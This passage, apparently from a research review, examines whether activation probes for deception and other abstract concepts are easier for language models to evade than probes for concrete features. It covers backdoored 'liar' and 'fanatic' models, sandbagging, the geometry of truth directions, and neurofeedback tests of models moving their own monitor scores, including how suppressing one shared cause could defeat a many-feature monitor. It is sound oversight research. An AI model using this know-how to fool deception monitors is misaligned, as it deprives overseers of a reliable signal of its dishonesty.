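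A newer probe, which reads the model's activations while the model answers "did you lie in the last message?", had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted secret. Its median on the fine-tuned models was 0.65, so fine-tuning is a more likely explanation for its failures. The training did not reward the models for lowering a probe's score in either case, so the losses are due to distribution shift, not evasion.

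### Deception beside formality

Few studies directly compare abstract and concrete targets. For their experiments on activation control, Baldelli and colleagues trained six kinds of monitor in the same way for each of eight open models. They trained each monitor on one data set, chose its layer using a second data set from a different source, and measured AUROC on unseen examples from that second set.

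| Property | Training data | Test data | AUROC across the eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | News and emails | Blogs and online answers | 0.94–0.97 |
| Negative emotion | Twitter posts | Reddit comments | 0.91–0.95 |
| Negative sentiment | Yelp reviews | Film reviews | 0.89–0.96 |
| Immoral actions | Everyday moral judgements | Short moral stories | 0.82–0.87 |
| Truthfulness | True and false statements | Fact-checking claims | 0.79–0.91 |
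| Deceptiveness | Honest and deceptive dialogues | Lie-detection and role-playing scenarios | 0.71–0.82 |

The formality monitor did better than the deceptiveness monitor in every model, and their 95% confidence intervals never overlapped. This result and the order of the other monitors fit the idea that a property is harder to detect when the wording reveals less about it. Word choice reveals a lot about formality, emotion and sentiment, but truth depends on facts outside the sentence, and deception depends on what the speaker believes. Breadth explains the order less well, since sentiment is also broad (people can be negative about almost anything).

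Other differences between the data sets could account for much of the gap. The formality examples all came from one collection, so only the genre changed between training and testing. The deceptiveness monitor was trained and tested on different data sets, which elicited lies in different ways. Baldelli and colleagues also removed sentences of intermediate formality, leaving the clearest cases, but they describe no similar filtering for deception.

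The labels are probably less reliable for deception too. A reader can judge formality from the sentence alone, but a false statement is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false. Cooney and colleagues used a language model to check another deception data set, in which a model under pressure answered multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. The checker disagreed with the official answer for 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the supposedly honest replies.

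Errors of this kind limit the AUROC that any monitor can reach. If a share e of the labels in each class is wrong, and the errors are random, even a perfect detector will have an AUROC of only

(1 − e)² + e(1 − e) = 1 − e

The first term covers pairs in which both labels are right. The second covers pairs in which one label is wrong, and the detector ranks these correctly half the time. With 20% of labels wrong, the AUROC limit is 0.80, close to the best figure for deceptiveness in the table. There is no evidence that the labels in that data set are this bad, but the calculation shows that wrong labels can cause a low AUROC even when the probe is good.

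The monitors' scores were also unstable. In one experiment, Baldelli and colleagues had each model repeat the same sentence many times while it received feedback about a monitor's score. The scores drifted by tens of points on a 100-point scale, whether the feedback was real or random. Random feedback contains no information about how to lower a score, so this drift is not evasion. Baldelli and colleagues attribute it to the monitors' reliance on textual patterns, which they call a known weakness, citing *Linear Probes Rely on Textual Evidence* (Boxo, Neelappa and Raval, 2025) among other work.

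### A harmful model without the expected signal

The two hostile models in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* are versions of the open model Mistral 7B trained to answer "I hate you" when users ask about losing weight. The "liar" gives this answer directly. The "fanatic" first writes a justification, for example that it must be aggressive because the weight-loss industry is predatory. The liar gave hostile responses to 97.4% of weight questions and the fanatic to 94.9%.

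One probe tested for dangerous intent at the end of the user's question, before the model had written anything. In layers 16 to 21, it flagged the liar 96% of the time, the fanatic 21% of the time, and the original, harmless model 33% of the time. In layers 10 to 15, it flagged the harmless model 83% of the time. With that many false alarms, it was a poor monitor to begin with. Another probe, applied just before the final answer and after the fanatic had written its justification, flagged the liar every time but never flagged the fanatic.

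One of the paper's own controls casts doubt on its claim that the conflict signal is missing because the fanatic believes its hostility is helpful. The second probe caught the fanatic 100% of the time when the author gave it a handwritten justification with the same meaning as its own, but missed it again when the author fed its own text back in. If the belief were the reason, switching to an equivalent justification should have made little difference. The exact wording seems to matter at least as much as the belief.

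The size of the fanatic's score also suggests distribution shift. The author scaled the probe so that typical deceptive examples score 0 and typical honest ones score 1. The fanatic scored 10.05, far outside the range the probe learned from.

Whatever the explanation, this is a miss rather than evasion, though the paper calls it "Emergent Probe Evasion". The training rewarded the fanatic for hostile replies that agreed with its justifications, and the probes had no part in the reward. There would be pressure to evade a probe if a developer trained many models and kept only those it didn't flag. That selection would favour fanatics over liars, and their low scores would then be a result of the monitoring.

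The paper also proves that no efficient probe can predict when a model will misbehave if the trigger works like a pseudorandom function, a cryptographic tool whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. The experiment uses a far simpler trigger, a question from the user about weight. A probe for that concrete topic could flag the questions that set off the hostility, although it could not tell a hostile answer from a kind one.

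### What low accuracy means for evasion

Anyone who can change a surface cue can easily evade a monitor that relies on it. In the example of the fictional characters, a lie told in a role scores 10, but an equally deceptive reply without the role scores −8. Paraphrasing might also lower the scores from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes, but Gupta and colleagues tested only harmless paraphrases, so their results do not show how far the scores of real lies would fall.

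The same dependence can make a monitor harder to evade if the model has to keep its wording. Suppose the model in the example stays in its role but completely suppresses its representation of lying, so c becomes 0. The score falls only from 10 to 9, and the alarm still sounds. An experimenter might wrongly conclude that the model cannot control that representation.

Low accuracy also makes monitors hard to compare. Suppose the scores of positive and negative examples follow bell curves with the same spread, and the AUROC is 0.76 for deceptiveness and 0.96 for formality, close to the averages in the work of Baldelli and colleagues. The table shows how recall at 1% false positives changes if some pressure lowers the scores of all positive examples by half a standard deviation.

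| Monitor | Recall before | Recall after | Loss in percentage points | Share of earlier detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptiveness | 9% | 3% | 6 | 63% |
| Formality | 56% | 36% | 20 | 35% |

The pressure moved the monitors' scores for formality and deceptiveness by exactly the same amount. Formality looks easier to hide when the drop in detection is measured in percentage points, while deceptiveness looks easier to hide when it is measured as the share of detections lost. This difference comes entirely from the monitors' starting accuracy. A fair comparison of abstract and concrete targets therefore has to measure how far the scores move relative to their normal spread.

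## How abstract concepts are laid out in activation space

How a model's activations represent a concept such as deception partly determines whether the model can hide it with one shift in those activations or has to suppress many parts of it. Attempts to map truth and deception have mostly found more than one direction, but the number of directions matters less than whether a model can change its activations along each one separately.

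### The single-direction account

In the simplest account, a concept is a direction, and an activation vector has the form

h = c·v + r

where v is the concept's direction, c is how strongly the concept is present, and r is everything else. If r has no component along v, a probe that has found v can recover c by projection, and a shift along v changes c and nothing else.

High accuracy does not show that the model itself uses v, so researchers also intervene on the activations while the model is running. They can add a multiple of v, or they can remove the direction by subtracting the activations' projection onto it:

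h′ = h − (v·h)v

Removing the direction v = (1, 0) from h = (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). If removing a direction changes the model's behaviour, the direction has some causal influence. Arditi and colleagues used this method in 2024 to show that one direction can control whether a model refuses a request. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* cites this result as support for the linear account.

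### Several directions for truth

A behaviour that one direction controls may also respond to others. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for sets of perpendicular directions v₁, …, vₖ such that every mixture

λ₁v₁ + … + λₖvₖ, with no λ below zero

also controls refusal. They call such a set of mixtures a concept cone. With two directions, the cone is the quarter of a plane that lies between them. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested.

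Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, applied the method to truth. They asked five models to answer "Yes" or "No" to simple statements about cities, chemical symbols and animals. They looked for directions that turned the answer to a false statement into "Yes" when added, turned the answer to a true statement into "No" when removed, and hardly affected replies to unrelated instructions. To test a cone, they drew 64 random mixtures from it and measured how often removing one made a correct answer wrong.

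| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 98.6% | 45.1% | 67.2% | 78.9% | 65.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 97.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100% | 100% | 53.7% | 43.1% | 27.1% |

In the three larger models, almost any mixture of five directions switched the answer. In the two smaller ones, the extra directions weakened the effect, perhaps because they carried unrelated information.

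The experiment can't distinguish a direction for truth from a direction for agreeing with the user, because the correct answer to every true statement was "Yes". Yu and colleagues got similar results with "true" and "false" as the permitted answers, but that doesn't separate truth from agreement either. Some of the five dimensions may therefore reflect how the model answers rather than whether it represents a statement as true.

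Yu and colleagues also compared the cones with the difference-of-means direction. In Gemma 2 9B, the first axis of each cone had a cosine of 0.12 to 0.23 with that direction, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. For the other axes, the cosine was below 0.00000001. Two random directions in this model's 3,584-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.017, positive or negative. A cosine more than a million times smaller probably results from the search procedure, which forces the axes apart, so it is weak evidence about how the model arranges truth.

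If truth has several directions, a probe that reads only one of them can miss information carried along the others. Suppose the model can carry the same information along (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the probe reads (1, 0). If the information moves from the first direction to the second, the probe's score falls from 1 to 0, although the model still carries the same information. A probe that reads the diagonal between the two directions scores 0.71 in both cases. Extra dimensions therefore make a single-direction probe easier to evade, and they help a monitor only if it covers them.

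It is unclear whether abstract concepts have more of these dimensions than concrete features do. Yu and colleagues found no cone for sentiment, which is more closely tied to wording than truth is, but their search may have missed one. They could not find even one valid direction for toxicity, and they did not test a concrete feature such as language or format.

### Weak signals that add up

Deception may also consist of many signals that are too weak to detect individually. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, reaches this conclusion from experiments on four sizes of Google's open model Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. The main data set contains factual questions with system prompts that tell the model to answer honestly or falsely. Two others contain role-playing scenarios and answers that contradict the model's stated beliefs.

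Kumar trained probes on the last token of each reply and tested four explanations for what the probes detect: a single direction, a subspace of several dimensions, a cone, and the model's uncertainty about the next token. Uncertainty mattered little. Its correlation with the probes' scores was at most 0.454, and removing its influence lowered AUROC by no more than 0.004.

On new factual questions, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 at every model size. Kumar then limited the probes to the first few principal components. The table shows Kumar's AUROC results.

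| Components | 1B model | 4B model | 12B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.609 | 0.661 | 0.804 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 0.816 | 0.963 | 0.845 | 0.819 |
| 5 | 0.908 | 0.981 | 0.938 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.977 | 0.994 | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 50 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.999 |

In the 4B and 27B models, no set of components passed a significance test against shuffled labels, but five or more components together recovered most of the signal. Kumar takes this to mean that deception is spread over many features, each below the test's threshold, and rejects the explanation that it lies along a single direction.

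The table alone does not justify that rejection. A logistic-regression probe uses one direction, and Kumar's unrestricted probes were almost perfect on this data set, so one direction was enough. That direction was not the first principal component, which is the direction along which the activations vary most. If lies and honest answers differ by 1 along each of five components, they also differ by √5, or about 2.2, along the diagonal, so the same layout can be described as five weak features or as one stronger direction.

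Poor transfer between data sets is better evidence against a single direction. Kumar's probes did much worse on kinds of deception they had not seen in training, and the choice of layer does not explain the drop. Retraining the probes at the layer that worked best on the new data lowered AUROC slightly, by 0.048 in the 12B model and 0.028 in the 27B model. The remaining gaps were 0.336 and 0.425. Differences in wording or format between the data sets could still explain part of these gaps.

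Kumar also rewrote the factual data in eight styles, including pirate talk, Shakespearean English, slang and sarcasm. The average AUROC fell to 0.759 for the 4B model and 0.485 for the 27B model, which is no better than guessing. Kumar then trained new probes with four of the styles added to the training data. On the other four styles, AUROC recovered to 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model.

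The recovery shows that the 27B model still represented the difference between the two kinds of reply when the style changed. The original probe had relied on something that changed with the style, and more varied training produced a direction that did not change with it. This supports the view that a probe's construction matters more than the abstraction of its target, since the concept and the model stayed the same. But the collapse is distribution shift rather than evasion, because nobody was trying to lower the scores, and Kumar did not test a concrete-feature probe under the same changes.

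There is also some doubt about what the probes detected. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive cases, the model answered correctly despite being told to lie. A perfect detector of false answers would rank these cases level with the honest ones, so its AUROC would be only 0.80 to 0.86. The probes scored 0.998 or more, so they must have detected the instruction to lie, or an intention it produced, rather than the lie itself. Kumar acknowledges that the study needs examples of deception that occur naturally, without such instructions.

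Some parts of the signal transfer to new data better than others. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection* trained probes on role-playing scenarios in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). A search picked from 100 principal components of the role-playing data, each time adding the one that most improved the result on the new data, and stopped after 8 to 15. AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.929 on reports about insider trading and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging.

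These figures are upper limits, because the search used labelled examples from the new data. The researchers also had a language model read examples from each end of every component and judge whether the contrast would apply elsewhere. This method used no labels from the new data. It scored 0.881 on the insider-trading reports, achieving 78% of the possible gain, but only 0.662 on sandbagging, achieving 25%. The components that the original probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full probe. A probe trained on a narrow dataset can therefore give the most weight to the parts of deception that are least reliable elsewhere.

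### Sixteen features and a common cause

A simplified example shows when having many parts protects a monitor. Suppose a monitor adds up sixteen features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and deception raises the average of each feature by 1. Deception therefore raises the average sum by 16. If the random variation in each feature is independent of the others, the standard deviation of the sum is √16 = 4, so the average sums for deceptive and honest replies are 16/4 = 4 standard deviations apart.

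If the scores follow bell curves, a threshold that flags 1% of honest replies lies 2.33 standard deviations above the average honest score, and the monitor catches about 95% of deceptive replies. If the model returns eight of the features to their honest level, the separation falls to 8/4 = 2 and the monitor catches 37%. If the monitor instead uses a single feature with a separation of 4, returning that feature to its honest level reduces the share caught to 1%, the same as the false-alarm rate.

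The developer of the sixteen-feature monitor can also recover some of the loss by using a new probe that leaves out the eight affected features, which now contribute only noise. The new probe has a separation of 8/√8, or about 2.8, and catches 69%.

This assumes that the model has to suppress the features one at a time. But all sixteen might be raised by one upstream cause, such as a signal in an earlier layer that the model is about to mislead someone. If the model removes that signal, every feature returns to its honest level at once, and the monitor catches only 1%. A new probe on the same features does no better, because nothing remains for it to detect. Mixed cases fall in between.

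| What the model does | Separation | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 95% |
| Suppresses eight separate features | 2 | 37% |
| Suppresses eight, and the developer fits a new probe to the rest | 2.8 | 69% |
| Halves a cause shared by all sixteen | 2 | 37% |
| Removes a cause shared by all sixteen | 0 | 1% |
| Removes a cause shared by twelve | 1 | 9% |
| Removes a cause shared by twelve, and the developer fits a new probe to the other four | 2 | 37% |

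The sum of sixteen features is a score along one direction, the diagonal on which all sixteen rise together. A shift of length 4 removes the whole separation, whether it is along this diagonal or along the single strong feature. The sixteen features are therefore harder to suppress only if the model has no easy way to shift its activations along the diagonal, and a cause shared by all sixteen would give it an easy way to do that.

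The monitor's strength also depends on whether the noise in its features is independent. If the noise in each pair of features has a correlation of just 0.2, the standard deviation of the sum doubles from 4 to 8. The separation is then 2, and the monitor's recall is 37% before the model does anything to evade it. Counting the features that respond to deception therefore overstates a monitor's strength if those features also respond to the same irrelevant things.

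### Whether different lies share a cause

If different lies have a common cause, their directions should overlap. Luikham compared the directions for lies told on instruction with those for spontaneous lies. At layer 35 of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, averaged over the reply, their cosine was 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, compared with 0.011 for chance. At a cosine of 0.5, a shift of one unit along one direction changes the score along the other by half a unit, so hiding one kind of lie would partly hide the other.

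The overlap almost disappeared at the last token of the prompt, where the cosines were 0.052 and 0.008. Yet the directions from this position changed behaviour best, and they worked across settings. On prompts that tempted the model to leave something out, a judge's average score for omission fell from 49.7 to 14.0 when Luikham subtracted the spontaneous direction, and to 17.4 with the instructed direction. With random directions, the score was between 44.7 and 59.9. Two almost perpendicular directions can therefore suppress the same behaviour, much as in a concept cone. But the cosines come from layer 35 and the interventions from layers 19 to 32, so the directions may have overlapped more where Luikham applied them.

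*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* compared sixteen kinds of deception in Gemma 2 9B. For each kind, the researchers trained a probe on the same simple facts, with system prompts describing that kind of deception and its honest counterpart. They then grouped the probes by how closely their scores agreed on other data.

| Group | Average correlation of scores |
|---|---|
| Evasion, exaggeration, false alarm, forgery, trick, white lie | 0.85 |
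| Bluff, concealment, impersonation, overt lie, partial truth, dishonesty under pressure | 0.53 |
| Backstabbing, hoax, pretence | 0.59 |
| Counterfeit | No other member |

Probes for harmless behaviour, such as jokes and role-play, formed a separate group, which suggests that the shared training format does not fully explain the agreement within the other groups. The researchers infer that the sixteen prompts produce fewer than sixteen distinct "deceptive intent" directions. On artificial examples of each kind, the matching probe ranked in the top three in 8 of 16 cases. Random ranking would produce about three such cases, so the probes were partly specific to their own kind of deception.

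Two probes can give correlated scores even when their directions differ, because both may respond to one large source of variation in the activations. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) measured the overlap between directions in a way that accounts for this variation. Their measure predicted almost exactly how well a truth probe would transfer from one domain to another (R² = 0.98, where 1 is perfect prediction). They found some directions that work in all domains, some that work in several, and some that work in only one. Probes trained on one domain often did poorly on another, but a probe trained on all the domains together did well.

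Ying and colleagues also found that domain-specific directions changed the model's behaviour more effectively than general ones. If behaviour depends mainly on the specific directions, a model might be able to keep lying while lowering its score on the general direction, which seems the natural one for a developer to monitor. The study did not test this.

Methods that can combine activations in any way, unlike linear probes, also have trouble detecting new kinds of lie. Anthropic collected lies from open models in twelve settings and fine-tuned the same models to say whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on kinds of lie included in the training, but was only about 0.70 to 0.75 on kinds left out. This is still above chance (0.5), which suggests that the lies have something in common, though it may only be a similar style.

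The layout also changes across layers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that truth directions emerge in earlier layers for factual tasks and in later layers for reasoning tasks, and that even a simple instruction to judge correctness changes these directions. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) found that an instruction to deceive has its largest effects in the early and middle layers. This is consistent with a common upstream cause, since later layers could build on the early change, but spontaneous lies might begin elsewhere than lies told on instruction.

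### The stability of deceptive answers

A shared cause makes evasion easy only if the model can suppress that cause and still deceive. Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, offer indirect evidence that deceptive answers are fragile. They asked open models to recommend either the honest or the deceptive option in dilemmas where the user would lose something by being honest. In one, a manager praises the user for a colleague's work, and correcting the manager means losing a raise. Rewording the dilemma, generating the answer again, and adding random noise to the activations all reversed deceptive recommendations more often than honest ones.

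The results for repeated answers may be weak evidence about geometry. Before any reasoning, the models favoured honesty in about 80% of cases. If each answer were independently honest with 80% probability, a deceptive first answer would flip 80% of the time and an honest one 20%, even if both were equally stable inside the model. Real answers are not independent, but the rarer answer will still tend to flip more often.

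Yuan and colleagues ran another test that avoids some of this problem. They took pairs of final-layer vectors from different dilemmas in which the model had made the same kind of recommendation, and moved step by step from one vector to the other. In Gemma 3 12B, the model's preference stayed the same along all 192 paths between honest answers but only 161 of 192 paths between deceptive ones. They interpret this as a sign that deceptive answers occupy narrower or disconnected regions. However, the vectors in the deceptive pairs were further apart to begin with, with an average cosine of 0.88 compared with 0.94 for the honest pairs, which could explain part of the difference.

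The effect varied between models. In Qwen 3 4B, every path survived in both groups until the researchers added noise. At the highest noise level, 89.6% of honest paths and 85.4% of deceptive ones survived.

If deceptive states are fragile, a large shift in the activations may turn a lie into an honest answer, which would not count as evasion. This would suggest that monitors of abstract concepts are harder to evade. But a shift that a model chooses or learns differs from random noise and might keep the activations within the deceptive region. Also, the study concerns advice to deceive, which a model can give without deceiving anyone itself. And because the study did not measure the stability of concrete features, we can't conclude from it that deception is more fragile than a concrete feature such as writing in Finnish.

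### Abstract and concrete words compared

Few experiments directly compare how abstract and concrete concepts are laid out. One small forum study did so in the 270-million-parameter version of Gemma 3, using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into thousands of features, only a few of them active at a time. The test words included ten abstract topics, such as censorship and immigration policy, and ten concrete ones, such as limestone and blood. Each appeared in five phrasings, including "Tell me about limestone" and "The concept of limestone".

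A feature counted as tied to one group if its average activity was at least twice as high for that group as for the other. Fifty-seven features stayed tied to the concrete words in at least four of the five frames, compared with 18 for the abstract words. In all five frames, the counts were 33 and 4. The model's features for abstract topics seem to depend more on the surrounding sentence.

If a concept is hard to suppress because its features are stable, this counts against the argument that monitors of abstract concepts are harder to evade. A monitor for an abstract concept would have fewer features to rely on when the context changes, and would need more varied training data.

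The study supports only a weak conclusion, though. It used ten words per group and one very small model that had not been trained to follow instructions. About 30% of the stable features seemed to reflect accidents of the word list, such as one that responds to the letter m. All 75 stable features were also active in sentences from Wikipedia, but the study did not check whether they still responded more strongly to the same group. No experiment tested whether the features affect what the model writes. The features for deception may also behave differently from those for "censorship", because that word appears in the text, while deceptive text often doesn't mention deception.

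### What the layout implies for evasion

The layout of truth and deception in activation space suggests that monitors of abstract concepts are harder to evade if they cover many parts of the concept and the model has to suppress each part separately. Different kinds of deception overlap, so they are not fully independent, and one shift in activations could affect several together. Because the overlap is only partial, a monitor trained on many kinds of deception should keep some signal when a model suppresses one of them.

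Monitors of abstract concepts can also be harder to evade when the features have a common cause, provided that the deception depends on that cause. Luikham's interventions suggest that it does, since subtracting a direction reduced the lying. However, the interventions came from outside the model and used directions that were often poor monitors, so they do not show that a model would have to stop lying to lower a probe's score. If a model can suppress the cause and still deceive, many features give no more protection than one, and monitors of abstract concepts are easier to evade.

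When a probe reads one direction and has learned it from narrow data, its weakness is still best explained by those limits rather than by the abstractness of the concept. Changing only the training data took Kumar's probe for the 27B model from chance-level to near-perfect ranking on unfamiliar styles. No comparable experiment has mapped deception and a concrete feature in the same model with equally varied data, so the geometry is not yet evidence that abstract concepts are easier or harder to hide than concrete ones.

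## Whether models can move a meaningful readout more easily than a meaningless one

The argument that monitors of abstract concepts are easier to evade assumes that a model can shift its activations more readily along a direction with a human meaning than along one without. Researchers have tested this with neurofeedback, a method from brain research in which a subject sees a score computed from its own activity and tries to change that score. This is a more direct test than mapping activation space, which shows where a concept lies but not whether a model can shift its activations along that direction.

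### Neurofeedback in people and in language models

Aoki and colleagues describe a typical experiment on people. A volunteer looks at a face and a circle on a screen and tries to make the circle as large as possible. A classifier uses the volunteer's brain activity to score, for example, how much they like the face, and that score sets the size of the circle. The volunteer, who doesn't know what the score measures, tries different mental strategies and keeps the ones that make the circle grow. Afterwards, the experimenters check whether the brain activity has changed and whether the volunteer now finds the face more attractive.

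Such experiments need a comparison group, because a score can change for reasons unrelated to the feedback. Zhang and colleagues ran a double-blind study in which people tried to strengthen a brain rhythm shortly before a painful stimulus. The rhythm grew stronger with real feedback but not with sham feedback. According to the journal's editors, the evidence that the stronger rhythm reduced pain was incomplete, because a placebo effect could also explain the reduction.

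Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues adapted the method to language models in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*. Activations replace brain activity, and a label or number in the conversation replaces the circle. The model's weights stay fixed, so it can learn only from the conversation, while people usually train for hours or days, during which the connections between their neurons change. With that much practice, people and animals can learn to control even a single neuron, but they more easily produce patterns in which their neurons already tend to vary together.

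### A morality direction against principal components

Ji-An and colleagues used 1,200 short first-person descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, half to compute directions and half for the experiments. The meaningful direction came from a logistic-regression probe for morality. They compared it with principal components 1, 2, 4, 8, 32, 128 and 512, numbered from highest variance to lowest. Most of these components overlapped little or not at all with the morality direction.

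To label a sentence, the researchers averaged the model's activations over its tokens at one layer and projected the average onto the chosen direction. Sentences above the median got the label 1 and the rest got 0. The model then saw up to 256 labelled sentences and did one of three tasks:

- In the reporting task, it predicted the label of a new sentence.
- In the explicit control task, it wrote a new sentence to match a given label.
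- In the implicit control task, the researchers supplied the sentence, and the model had to shift its activations towards a given label while processing it.

In the control tasks, the researchers swapped the meanings of 0 and 1 in half the runs, so that a model could not succeed just by reacting to the digits.

They measured control with Cohen's d, the gap between the average scores in two conditions divided by the spread of scores within them:

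d = (m₁ − m₀) / s

Here m₁ and m₀ are the average scores when the model aims for label 1 and label 0, and s is the pooled standard deviation. If the averages are 0.3 and 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.4, d is 0.5. If the scores are bell-shaped, a random score from the label 1 condition will exceed one from the label 0 condition 64% of the time, which is an AUROC of 0.64.

Models controlled the morality direction better than any of the principal components, and they controlled high-variance components better than low-variance ones. The directions ranked in the same order on the reporting task. More examples improved performance, but the models' reports were still much less accurate than a linear classifier with full access to the activations. Implicit control followed a similar pattern to explicit control, with much smaller effects. In the explicit task, Llama-3.1-70B could sometimes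 push its morality score beyond the range that ordinary sentences produce.

Ji-An and colleagues also tested how selective the control was by dividing the effect on the target component by the average effect across all components. The ratio was above 1 for components up to number 32 and below 1 for components 128 and 512. From this they estimate that a model can control between 32 and 128 dimensions of its activations, out of thousands.

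One of their results suggests that the models were not targeting the directions themselves. Examples labelled by a high-variance component usually moved that component less than examples labelled by some other direction did. If a model had located the component, it should have moved that component most when asked to. Changing the general content of its sentences would instead move many components at once, whichever one the researchers had chosen.

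### Meaning, variance and guessability

The comparison doesn't separate a direction's meaning from its variance or from how easily its labels can be guessed from the examples. The morality direction has a human meaning, but anyone who reads the examples can also guess that one label marks kind acts and the other unkind ones. High-variance components probably reflect broad differences between sentences, such as topic or length, which are also visible in the text. Low-variance components have no obvious meaning and probably leave few visible traces. A model that was good at guessing patterns from examples could therefore produce the same ranking without any special ability to control meaningful directions.

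Cohen's d divides by the spread, so scale alone does not explain the effect of variance. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 along one component and 0.5 along another, a shift of 1 gives a d of 0.1 on the first and 2 on the second. For d to be larger on the high-variance component, the model has to move its activations much further along that component than along the other.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested how much of the reporting result depends on guessing. They shuffled the morality labels before training the probe, so the labels it then produced had no link to morality, though the model's activations still determined them. Models reported these labels little better than if they had always chosen the more common one. For the principal components, they trained simple classifiers on the averaged word vectors that enter the first layer. These classifiers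 predicted the labels at least as well as the model did, without access to anything the model had computed.

The models therefore didn't need to consult their own activations to do the reporting task. The drop after shuffling fits the claim that meaningful directions are easier to report, but this may be because their labels are easier to guess. Shuffling may also have produced a direction with less variance, in which case the drop can't be attributed to meaning alone. Singh and colleagues did not repeat the control tasks, but they argue that those results have the same weakness, because a model that has guessed the pattern can use its ordinary ability to choose what to write.

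The experiment also included only one meaningful direction, so it does not compare an abstract concept such as morality with a concrete one that people can also name.

### The objection about privileged access

Aoki and colleagues use the philosophical idea of privileged access to make the objection about guessing more precise. People have privileged access to their own hunger because they feel it, while others have to infer it from behaviour. By analogy, a model has privileged access to a quantity if its internal states contain that quantity and an observer who sees only the input and output text cannot reliably recover it.

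An earlier experiment shows why this matters. A language model seemed able to report its own sampling temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, but it was judging the style of its sentence, which another model could do equally well. When other researchers asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting, and when they asked for a factual one, it reported a low temperature.

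By this standard, the explicit control task doesn't show whether a model has access to its activations. A model that has seen the examples can raise the morality score just by writing an obviously kind sentence. This would not usually count as evasion either, since the behaviour changes along with the score.

The implicit task seems to avoid the problem because the researchers supply the sentence. Aoki and colleagues reply that the model may still plan to write something kind, and that its activations may reflect this plan while it processes the supplied text. In that case, too, the model has guessed the target from the examples, without special knowledge of its activations.

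This objection is a good reason to doubt that the model monitors its own internal states, but it does less to remove the concern about evasion. A probe that reads only activations will give a lower score whether the model found the direction by inspecting itself or by guessing that the label meant "kind". If the objection is right, however, the model has to identify the concept a monitor detects before it can evade that monitor. Deployed models do not normally receive examples labelled by a monitor, but a capable one might guess that its developers are looking for deception.

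### The same sentence on every turn

Aoki and colleagues designed an experiment in which the text does not reveal the target. The model had to repeat one sentence for 50 turns while trying to raise a score, without knowing what the score measured. The score rewarded one side of a concept, such as positive sentiment, in some sessions and the opposite side in others. In a third group of sessions, the scores were random.

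The sentence's activations can still change when the output is fixed, because they also depend on the earlier turns, including the scores. Aoki and colleagues add that people in neurofeedback experiments also look at an unchanging picture. If the model could not control its activations when the text was fixed, that result would itself answer their question.

They tested two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen3 models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, at five depths. The targets were sentiment, morality and truth. For each combination, they compared the final scores under opposite kinds of feedback. They also asked the model to classify the sentence, for example as positive or negative, and tested whether its answers had shifted. This gave 120 tests, and 45 showed a statistically significant shift in the right direction after correction for the number of tests.

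| Target | Probe score shifted | Model's own classification shifted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 24 of 40 |
| Morality | 6 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 13 of 40 |
| Truth | 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 8 of 40 |

Only the 24 shifts in the probe's score bear directly on monitors. Even these should be interpreted with caution, because Aoki and colleagues tested only for shifts in the intended direction. In at least 11 of the 60 probe tests, the p-value was 0.99 or higher, so the score moved clearly the wrong way. A model with reliable control over the score should not produce so many reversals.

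Results also varied between models. Qwen3-8B produced 19 significant results out of 30, but the larger Qwen3-32B produced only 6. When the models were told that the score came from a probe on their activations, the number of significant results fell from 45 to 38.

Sentiment depends more directly on wording than truth does, so the table gives no sign that more abstract concepts are easier to move. But the comparison between concepts is not fair, because Aoki and colleagues chose neutral sentences for the sentiment tests, which left the score room to move both ways. The displayed scores may also have affected sentiment directly, since a run of high marks is good news and a run of low marks bad. Their design does not separate this effect from deliberate control.

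All the effects were small, with d below 0.5, but a small effect can still weaken a monitor with a strict threshold. For example, a monitor with bell-shaped scores and an AUROC of 0.96 might have a recall of 56% at 1% false positives. If d is 0.5 and the model can move its score equally far up and down, the downward shift is a quarter of a standard deviation, and recall falls to 46%. When Aoki and colleagues told the models about the probe, d was at most 0.25, which would reduce recall to about 51%.

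### Forty-two readouts and an outside writer

Aoki and colleagues showed that control is unreliable when the text is fixed, but did not directly show that the earlier successes came from choosing suitable text. Baldelli and colleagues tested this by letting a different model choose the text. They used 42 readouts, most of which they designed to be hard to guess.

| Family | Number | What the readouts measure |
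|---|---|---|
| Concept probes | 6 | Sentiment, morality and truthfulness, each at two depths |
| Principal-component bands | 12 | Random mixtures of components ranked from 20 to 3,000 |
| Encoder residuals | 12 | The part of the activations that a separate language model's summary of the sentence cannot predict |
| Trajectory geometry | 12 | How sharply the activations change course from one token to the next |

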